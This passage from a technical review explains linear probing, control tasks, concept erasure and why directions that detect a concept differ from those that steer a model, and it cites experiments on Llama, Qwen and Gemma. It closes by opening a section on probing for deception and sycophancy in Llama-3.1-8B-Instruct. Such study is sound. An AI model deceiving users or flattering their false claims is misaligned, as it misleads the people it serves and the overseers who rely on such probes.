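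Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags. This difference supported using linear probes, although even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore come from making individual words easier to recognise.

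Later work has treated control tasks as one check among several. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can easily game a method that ignores the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. It therefore treats probing as an optimisation of both. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its own prompt-based method reached 74% on such a task, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. An activation that identifies the word also determines the word's random tag, so control accuracy depends partly on the activations.

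More recent controls target the shortcut most likely in a particular dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which ones help the model solve the task when transplanted. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

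A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on a correlated feature. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which seems too strong. In the earlier example of a dataset whose false statements mostly contain "not", a probe that detected this word would predict truth well but fail on a control task that gave each city a random label, so its selectivity would be high.

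### Information that the model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep information that is useless for their task. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. The other was a sample of the same size with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to predict tense from the encoders' sentence vectors, and did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

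The probes did about equally well in both cases. For one encoder, accuracy on tense was 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% when it could have helped. Across four encoders and three properties, the difference was never more than 2.7 points. Much of the information came from the word vectors used to initialise the encoders. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but it still barely depended on whether tense was useful.

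They also built an artificial task in which the model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was noise for the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller encoders kept less of this noise.

These probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, and the encoders were older and simpler than transformers, so the experiments don't directly measure linear decodability in language models. Recent work on transformers supports the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. It ranks the features by their alignment with the probe and by their influence on the model's output, and the two rankings overlap by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped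 the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe therefore uses some features that the model also uses and many that hardly affect the model's answers.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a concept and its broader category were linearly decodable in all four models tested. The corresponding directions influenced word predictions fairly well in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

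### How a probe picks up correlated features

A probe will naturally use a correlated feature if this makes its predictions more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a max-margin probe may do so even when the concept's own features already allow perfect accuracy. Their result has four conditions:

1. The concept's own features and the other features occupy separate coordinates.
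2. The concept's own features separate the two classes perfectly.
3. Among the examples closest to the hyperplane of the best probe that uses only the concept's features, the other features also separate the classes.
4. The activations are centred, so that the hyperplanes pass through the origin.

Under these conditions, the max-margin probe gives some weight to the other features.

To see why, start with the best probe that uses only the concept's features, and let u be its weight vector, scaled to length 1. By condition 3, there is a unit vector e among the other features that classifies all the closest examples correctly. Rotate u towards e by a small angle θ. The signed distance of example i from the hyperplane becomes

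cos θ · yᵢ(u·hᵢ) + sin θ · yᵢ(e·hᵢ).

For small θ, the first term shrinks by a fraction of about θ²/2, while the second grows in proportion to θ. The closest examples therefore move away from the hyperplane. Other examples may move towards it, but they started further away, so a small enough rotation leaves them outside the old margin. The new probe has a larger margin, so the original one was not the max-margin probe.

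A max-margin probe can use another feature even when truth alone separates the statements. Let the first coordinate represent truth and the second some other feature, such as how common the place name is. The true statements are at (1, 0.5) and (3, −1), and the false ones are at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 1). The direction (1, 0) uses only truth, makes no errors and has a margin of 1. But the max-margin direction is (0.89, 0.45), with a margin of 1.12. It gives the second feature half as much weight as truth, although that feature has the wrong sign for two of the four statements. The max-margin probe would therefore misclassify a new true statement at (1, −3), which the probe that uses only truth would classify correctly.

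The example also shows why condition 3 matters. If we add a true statement at (1, −0.5) and a false one at (−1, 0.5), the second feature no longer separates the closest examples, and the max-margin direction returns to (1, 0). Kumar and colleagues prove that condition 3 is both necessary and sufficient when the concept has a single feature. A few examples near the boundary can determine whether the probe is clean, even if the overall correlation is weak or in the opposite direction.

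The theorem covers max-margin probes. Logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution only on separable data, and only slowly. When the classes overlap, a logistic probe can still use correlated features because they improve its predictions. This may be acceptable for a monitor that only needs to predict the label, as long as the correlation lasts. It is a bigger problem when researchers interpret the weight vector as the concept's direction.

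### Decodability and the mean difference

Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor beats a constant one under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This result covers log loss and squared error, but not the number of errors, which is not convex in the predictor's output.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If the class means are equal, a linear predictor has the same average score in both classes, so a constant predictor that outputs this average does at least as well.

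For the other direction, take log loss and start from the best constant predictor, which has w = 0. If p is the fraction of positive examples, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is

−p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋).

If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, so a small step in the direction of the mean difference reduces the loss. The linearly usable information is therefore positive exactly when the class means differ. In the earlier example with two random coordinates, both class means are at the origin, so no linear probe could use the information.

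The theorem needs a qualification when researchers measure decodability by AUROC. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, a linear score can be informative about ranking even if the class means are equal. Suppose the score of a true statement is 1 with probability 3/4 and −3 otherwise, and the score of a false statement is −1 with probability 3/4 and 3 otherwise. Both means are zero, but the AUROC is 0.56, and the sign of the score classifies 75% of statements correctly. Logistic regression would not find this score, because the best weight it can give the score is zero. If a logistic probe has lower log loss on new data than a constant prediction, the class means must differ.

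Every successful probe of this kind therefore comes with a candidate steering vector, the mean difference. But the theorem applies to any label, including one that the model never uses and that only correlates with something it does use, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model "has a direction" for the concept. The mean difference can also mix features. In the four-point example it is (4, −0.5), so steering along it would also change the second feature, in the opposite direction from steering along the max-margin probe's weights.

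In a finite sample, even random labels almost always give a nonzero difference between the class means. With 1,000 activations per class in 4,096 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each dimension, this difference has a length of about 2.9. The true mean difference in the earlier example of overlapping normal distributions has a length of 2, so length alone is not evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

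### Erasure as a test of use

If a model relies on some decodable information, removing that information should make it perform worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test BERT, a model that predicts missing words. They removed properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a probe, removes the direction of its weights from the activations, and repeats with a new probe. They found that probing accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected the model's predictions.

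Belrose and colleagues derive a gentler method, LEACE, from their theorem. To prevent any linear predictor from beating a constant, it is enough to make the class means equal. For a yes-or-no label, let δ be the mean difference, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE replaces h by

h − [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ.

This moves both class means to μ. Of all affine maps that do this, it changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It uses Σ⁻¹δ to measure how much to remove from each activation, then subtracts that amount along δ.

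The method used to remove a property can change the conclusion about which layers rely on it. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment for parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The earlier evidence about where BERT relies on parts of speech may therefore partly reflect the loss of hundreds of other dimensions.

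They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. An older eraser, which does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised the loss to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The comparison with random subspaces supports this, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. In Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that baseline, so some of the damage probably has another cause.

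Correlated features are one such cause. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. They then applied INLP with data in which the concept and the classifier's task were correlated. Removing only the concept should have left accuracy unchanged. But after enough rounds of removing information about negation words, the accuracy of a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences fell to chance. Accuracy also fell below 60% on two Twitter tasks. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers relied on the erased concepts.

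In the four-point example, removing the max-margin direction (0.89, 0.45) moves the true statement at (3, −1) to (1, −2). The truth coordinate is still positive, so some of the concept remains. The second coordinate, a feature that the erasure should not have changed, has doubled.

Better erasers cannot fully solve this problem. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals its number, so erasing all information about number would also require erasing the verb's identity. They propose measuring the information in a subspace as if its contents varied independently of everything else. In experiments with real models, one dimension was enough to control whether a verb was singular or plural, but not grammatical gender in French.

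A model that performs equally well after LEACE erases a concept may not need the concept, or it may still be recovering it. LEACE removes only what linear predictors can use, so later nonlinear layers may recover the concept from what remains, or from other token positions. Classes with equal overall means can also still differ within subgroups. For example, true statements might score higher than false ones about cities but lower about vocabulary, so the differences cancel overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task.

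Recent evaluations of concept erasure check both how much of the concept remains and what else has changed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) requires that, after a perfect removal, a validation probe assign equal probability to every value of the concept. *MANCE* (2026) trains a new nonlinear probe to detect remaining information, measures the drop in accuracy on other concepts, and compares erasers at the same size of drop. A fall in the model's performance after erasure is good evidence that the model depends on the concept only if the eraser passes checks like these and random erasure does much less harm.

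### Does probing accuracy predict performance?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models whose activations reveal more about syntax also perform better on syntactic tests. They compared 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained three kinds of probe on sentences whose grammatical structure is given as a tree linking each word to the word it depends on. The first, the structural probe, applies a linear map to the activations so that distances between words match their distances in the tree. The second is a variant of the first, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. All three compute distances after the linear map, so they are somewhat more flexible than a linear classifier.

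The performance test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair consists of an acceptable sentence and a similar unacceptable one, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether the share of tree links that a probe recovered from the acceptable sentences predicted the model's BLiMP accuracy:

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
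|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of links recovered corresponds to a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, and none of the slopes was statistically significant. When the researchers analysed 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relation only for anaphor agreement (such as choosing between "himself" and "herself"), and only with the first two probes. They distrust this result because a control probe, trained to predict similarities in word meaning, also predicted performance on one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

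Results for individual sentences were similar. For four difficult test sets, the researchers checked whether the structural probe found the link most relevant to the correct answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40–60% of the time for most models, which is about what we would expect if the two outcomes were unrelated and one of them occurred half the time. The researchers also compared how much of the tree the probe recovered when the model chose correctly and when it did not. Only 8 of the 67 sets showed significantly better recovery for correct choices in at least five models.

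Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing "does not at all predict" performance on targeted tests, but 32 models are too few to establish this. The p-value for the structural probe implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so a modest relation remains possible. The study also covers only English and includes no interventions, so it cannot determine whether any of the models use the syntactic information the probes found. Still, it gives a good reason not to substitute probing accuracy for tests of what a model can do.

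## Why can the best direction for detection be a poor one for steering?

The best direction for detecting a concept cancels out variation unrelated to it, while a good steering direction has to change something that later layers respond to. A vector can therefore separate true statements from false ones very well but barely affect the model's output, or even push it the wrong way. The difference between the two classes' mean activations is usually the safer choice for steering, but it can also fail, because we cannot tell from labelled activations alone how later layers use them.

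### Filters and patterns

The same problem arises in brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal comes from. In one of their examples, electrode A records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and electrode B records only the heartbeat. Subtracting B from A recovers the brain signal, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). Electrode B's weight is as large as A's, although B records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

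Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter, because it extracts a signal and cancels noise. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In this example the pattern is (1, 0).

Every linear probe has a pattern. To find it for a probe with score s = w·h, subtract the averages from h and s, and write

h = as + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging gives Cov(h, s) = a·Var(s). If Σₕ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, then Cov(h, s) = Σₕw and Var(s) = w·Σₕw, so

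a = Σₕw / (w·Σₕw).

The pattern a describes how much each coordinate changes on average when the probe's score rises by 1.

Filters and patterns differ greatly in real recordings. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from 59 electrodes on the scalp of a person resting with closed eyes. For each rhythm's filter and pattern, they looked for a single source in the brain that would produce the same values at the electrodes. Such sources reproduced the patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but reproduced the filters poorly, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56.

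For a yes-or-no concept, the best filter and its pattern have simple formulas. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance matrix within each class, assumed to be the same for both. A probe w separates the average scores of the two classes by w·Δμ, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation of √(w·Σw). The ratio

d′ = w·Δμ / √(w·Σw)

is largest for w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, the discriminant direction. If both classes are normally distributed, no other score has a higher AUROC, not even a nonlinear one.

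To find the discriminant's pattern, let π be the share of true statements. The total covariance consists of the variation within the classes and the variation between them:

Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying this by w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

Σₕw = [1 + π(1 − π)(Δμ·Σ⁻¹Δμ)] Δμ.

The factor in square brackets is a positive number, so the pattern points along Δμ. The discriminant direction and the mean difference therefore describe the same signal, the first as a filter and the second as a pattern. LEACE, the erasure method from the previous section, combines the two.

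### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have just two coordinates. The first depends on whether a statement is true and on how familiar its place names are. The second depends on familiarity but not on truth. The mean difference between true and false statements is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9.

The discriminant direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42° from the mean difference. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate removes most of the effect of familiarity, so the variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.19 while the class averages stay 1 apart. For normal distributions the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives about 0.95 for the discriminant direction and 0.76 for the mean difference. The second coordinate greatly improves detection when combined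 with the first, even though its AUROC is 0.5 by itself.

We can confirm with the pattern formula that the discriminant isolates truth. With equally many true and false statements, Σₕ has rows (1.25, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0), which points along Δμ. But if we use Δμ as a probe, its pattern points along (1, 0.72), because statements that score high on the first coordinate often contain familiar place names.

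The effect of steering depends on how later layers use the activation h. Suppose they compute a preference for answering "TRUE" as u·h, for some vector u. Adding αv to h then changes this preference by αu·v. The table gives the change when αv has length 1.

| Direction of push | AUROC as a probe | Later layers use h₁ | Later layers use h₂ | Later layers use ½h₁ + h₂ | Later layers use h₁ − 0.9h₂ |
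|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Discriminant, (0.74, −0.67) | 0.95 | 0.74 | −0.67 | −0.30 | 1.35 |
| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.90 |

If the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, the model answers "TRUE" when the place names are familiar. Pushing along the mean difference does not change the answer. Pushing along the discriminant makes "TRUE" less likely, because it lowers the familiarity coordinate. Pushing along (0, 1) makes "TRUE" more likely, although the class means do not differ in that direction and a probe along it performs at chance.

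These outcomes all occur with the same activations and labels, so we cannot determine from the activations alone which direction will steer the model. The discriminant is even the best steering direction of the three if the later layers compute the same score as the probe.

When the later layers are linear, adding the mean difference Δμ changes the output score by u·Δμ, which equals the model's average score for true statements minus its average score for false ones. Adding Δμ therefore raises the score whenever the model already scores true statements higher on average. The discriminant lacks this guarantee. For example, if the later layers use ½h₁ + h₂, the model scores true statements higher on average, but pushing along the discriminant lowers the score. In a real network the later layers are nonlinear, so the guarantee for Δμ holds only approximately and for small pushes.

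### Why the angle depends on the coordinates

The 42° angle between the discriminant and the mean difference depends on the units. If we measure the second coordinate in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times larger and the probe's weight on it shrinks to −0.09. The mean difference is still (1, 0), so the angle falls to 5°. With units ten times the original size, the weight becomes −9 and the angle rises to 84°. Each statement's probe score is the same in all three cases.

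Changing coordinates can also reduce the angle between the mean difference and the best probe to zero. If we replace the first coordinate with h₁ − 0.9h₂ and keep the second, the mean difference is still (1, 0), and the best probe becomes (1, 0) too, because the new first coordinate is the discriminant's score.

A change of coordinates h → Ah turns a displacement v into Av and a probe w into A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The displacement changes the probe's score by the same amount in both coordinate systems, since (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v. The angle between the probe and the displacement generally changes, because computing it requires an inner product between two vectors that transform differently. Rotations preserve the angle because A⁻ᵀ equals A. The analysis by Yao and colleagues implies that cosines between probes and steering vectors are meaningful if we allow only rotations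 and uniform scaling. Adding the probe's weights to an activation also requires a fixed scale.

Adding the probe's weights to the activations in the original coordinates shifts them by (1, −0.9). Doing the same in the coordinates that made the angle disappear produces a shift that corresponds to (1, 0) in the original coordinates. The same classifier therefore gives different interventions depending on the coordinates used. The mean difference avoids this ambiguity because it is already a displacement and its definition needs no inner product.

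The causal inner product discussed earlier is one way to choose the geometry. This choice also affects which probe a regularised fit returns, because rescaling a coordinate changes the penalty on ‖w‖².

### When the two directions coincide

The discriminant and the mean difference point the same way exactly when ΣΔμ is a positive multiple of Δμ. In the simplest case, the within-class variance is equal in all directions, so Σ⁻¹ only rescales Δμ. The two directions still coincide when the variance differs between directions, as long as the mean difference lies along a principal axis of the within-class variation. Complete neural collapse, described earlier, also aligns the max-margin probe with the mean difference.

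The discriminant can differ in direction from the mean difference even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. If Δμ = (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 4, the discriminant is proportional to (1, 0.25), which is 31° from the mean difference. It gives the second coordinate less weight because that coordinate is noisier, even though the class means differ equally in both.

Even when the two directions coincide, steering along them may not work. In the two-dimensional example, both become (1, 0) when the correlation is zero. If later layers respond only to the second coordinate, moving the activation along (1, 0) doesn't change their output.

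### Directions with little variance

The discriminant divides by variance, so it can give a lot of weight to directions in which activations hardly vary. In the example, the variation within each class has two principal axes, (1, 1) with variance 1.9 and (1, −1) with variance 0.1. The mean difference has equal components along both, so the discriminant gives the second axis 19 times as much weight as the first.

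Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study what this does to probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. For ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error, the probe's weight along each principal axis of the activations is

(covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the weight can become very large when the variance is small. Even an axis unrelated to the target has some covariance with it in a finite sample, typically of size σ_vσ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations along the axis and of the target. Dividing this by σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. With the penalty, the weight goes to zero instead.

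As the regularisation strength λ grows, the probe's direction moves from the discriminant towards the covariance between activations and target. For a yes-or-no concept, this covariance is proportional to the mean difference, so a heavily regularised probe points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Llama-2-7B. The small transformer predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states, so they could calculate exactly the correct probability of each state and the correct output after any change to those probabilities. In Llama-2-7B, they probed for the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's value and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's. For comparison, they found other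 directions by directly optimising the result of such interventions.

| Network | Direction | Prediction error of the probe | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | Optimised for intervention | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
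| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Optimised for intervention | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The unregularised probes had the lowest prediction error but the worst intervention results. In Llama-2-7B, the error without any intervention is 13.7.

The Llama comparison needs caution because Emneby and colleagues evaluated the probes on the same data they had fitted them on, and with 8,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions an unregularised probe can fit a good deal of noise. This does not explain the result for the small transformer, because its data contained every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. The researchers also chose the ridge penalty that gave the best intervention result, so the table shows what regularisation can achieve when tuned for steering. A penalty tuned for prediction might not work as well.

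As the regularisation strength λ grows, the weights approach Δμ, which makes them a more sensible displacement, but the probe's score picks up more noise. In the two-dimensional example, a probe along (1, 0) responds to familiarity as well as truth, although (1, 0) is the correct pattern for truth. This is compatible with Haufe and colleagues' claim that regularising a classifier does not make its weights interpretable, because they ask which signal the probe extracts.

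### The comparisons from 2023

The idea that detection and steering need different directions in language models goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023). They wanted LLaMA-7B to give more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A transformer layer contains several attention heads that each combine information from different tokens. They fitted a probe to the output of every head, and the best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model generated its answer.

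"Inference-Time Intervention" compared three directions for shifting a model's activations toward truthful answers: the probe's weights, the mean difference, and a direction found by contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method. To make the comparison fairer, it gave each direction length 1 and multiplied it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. Moving along the probe's weights is equivalent to one step of gradient descent to make the probe classify the activation as truthful. This changes the probe's score fastest, but the model's answer may depend on something else. The mean difference steered best.

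Marks and Tegmark found the same ordering a few months later, in the experiment described in the first section. They also used the mean difference as a probe, which they called mass-mean probing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) supports their result with a different intervention, which reflects each activation across a hyperplane perpendicular to the probe's weights instead of adding a vector. The mean difference again affected the output most, although the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where it worked best as a probe on new kinds of data.

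These studies compare a few fixed directions. They leave open whether a direction between the probe and the mean difference would steer better than both, and whether a direction that steers better does so by disturbing the model more.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, address both questions. They consider all directions of the form

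w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. Increasing λ moves the direction away from the discriminant and towards the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example τ is 1, and the direction at λ = τ is 24° from the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.87. At λ = 10τ the angle is 5° and the AUROC is 0.78.

In that example the best probe has λ = 0. With real activations, a little regularisation helps because researchers have to estimate Σ from fewer examples than there are dimensions, and the resulting estimate has no inverse.

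Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and ran their main experiments at one layer slightly before the middle of each model. They tested truthfulness with answers from TruthfulQA and sentiment with 2,000 Yelp reviews. They measured how well each direction worked as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in log-probability of the correct answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the odds of positive words relative to negative ones.

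They measured the side effect of steering as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and steered next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They then compared each direction at the strength that produced the same small divergence. This prevents a direction from scoring best merely because it disrupts the model more on neutral text, though disruption on the actual task could still differ.

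The best probes had λ close to τ and AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. The strongest steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99–111% of its effect. Directions between the two steered better than either, with 27–56% more effect than the mean difference on data not used to choose them.

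### Where the result holds

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. For each combination of layer, model and concept, they found the range of directions within one standard error of the best probe and the corresponding range for steering. In 59 of 60 combinations, the steering range lay further towards the mean difference, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all.

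A layer where probing works well can still be a poor layer for steering. For truthfulness in Llama, the best AUROC was nearly the same at layer 10 (0.946) and layer 28 (0.937). But steering with the mean difference raised the correct answer's relative log-probability by 0.455 at layer 10 and by only 0.011 at layer 28.

A simple calculation explains much of the result. Suppose a push changes the behaviour only through its component along the mean difference, Δμ. A direction's effect is then proportional to its cosine with Δμ times the strongest push the limit on side effects allows. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ, which was not enough to compensate. Across the 14 directions tested for each model and concept, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The calculation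 underestimated the effect of intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the movement perpendicular to Δμ must have helped there.

The clearest example of a vector that steers but hardly detects is Gemma's mean difference. It had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet adding it changed the model's behaviour on both. Most of its length seems to lie along directions where activations vary greatly for other reasons, and this variation makes the classes hard to tell apart in individual texts.

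One possible objection is that the probes and the steering experiments used different texts. The sentiment probe received up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase about the experience. For truthfulness, the steering prompt included an instruction that the probe's text lacked. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control with matching texts. The best steering directions were again closer to the mean difference than the best probes in all six combinations of model and concept, but some of the other results changed. The last two columns give the effect at λ = τ relative to that of the mean difference:

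| Concept | Model | Best AUROC, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

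For sentiment, the direction at λ = τ became a much weaker steering vector. The advantage of intermediate directions over the mean difference disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The finding that sentiment probes steer well therefore depends heavily on fitting them to texts longer than the steering prompts.

The result was reversed for truthfulness in Gemma. The direction at λ = τ, which detects about as well as the best probe, steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect without the instruction. The best steering direction lay between the two, at 3τ to 10τ. It is therefore safer to conclude that the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing is, rather than that the mean difference always steers better than a probe.

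The size of the gap between probing and steering depends on the concept, and it was smaller for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for it from questions that the model never answered correctly in six attempts, and steered along it to make the model say that it did not know. On questions where the model gave varying wrong answers, the probe direction was 73–100% as effective as the mean difference.

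The study has other limits. It uses closed-form discriminants instead of probes trained by gradient descent, and its truthfulness results come from a single dataset. A change in log-probability also may not change the model's answer.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested the two transformation rules by moving directions from one model to another. They fitted a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's, using 12,800 neutral texts, and another map N from B back to A. A steering vector v from A becomes Mv in B. A probe w from A becomes Nᵀw, because its score on an activation h of B should be w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h. If the models had the same number of dimensions and N were the exact inverse of M, this would be the inverse transpose rule.

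Probes and steering vectors need different rules when moved between models, and using the wrong rule can make a direction useless. Probes moved into Gemma with the correct rule kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, but with the rule for steering vectors they kept between −10% and 17%. Gemma's mean difference, moved into Llama and Qwen as a steering vector, had 62–81% of the effect of their own mean differences, but between −13% and 7% when moved as if it were a probe.

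Across all pairs of models and both concepts, transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, and transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. Probes kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that directions for detecting a concept correspond more closely across models than directions for changing it, but the evidence is fairly weak. AUROC cannot rise above 1, so a good probe can lose much of its separation d′ without losing much AUROC. Probes kept only 65–79% of their d′, and by that measure they kept the larger share in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than the neutral ones, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

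### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same pattern holds in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, awareness that a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. They compared mean differences with logistic regression. They also compared three ways of handling a text's many tokens: using only the last token, averaging them all, and using a probe that learns how much attention to give each one.

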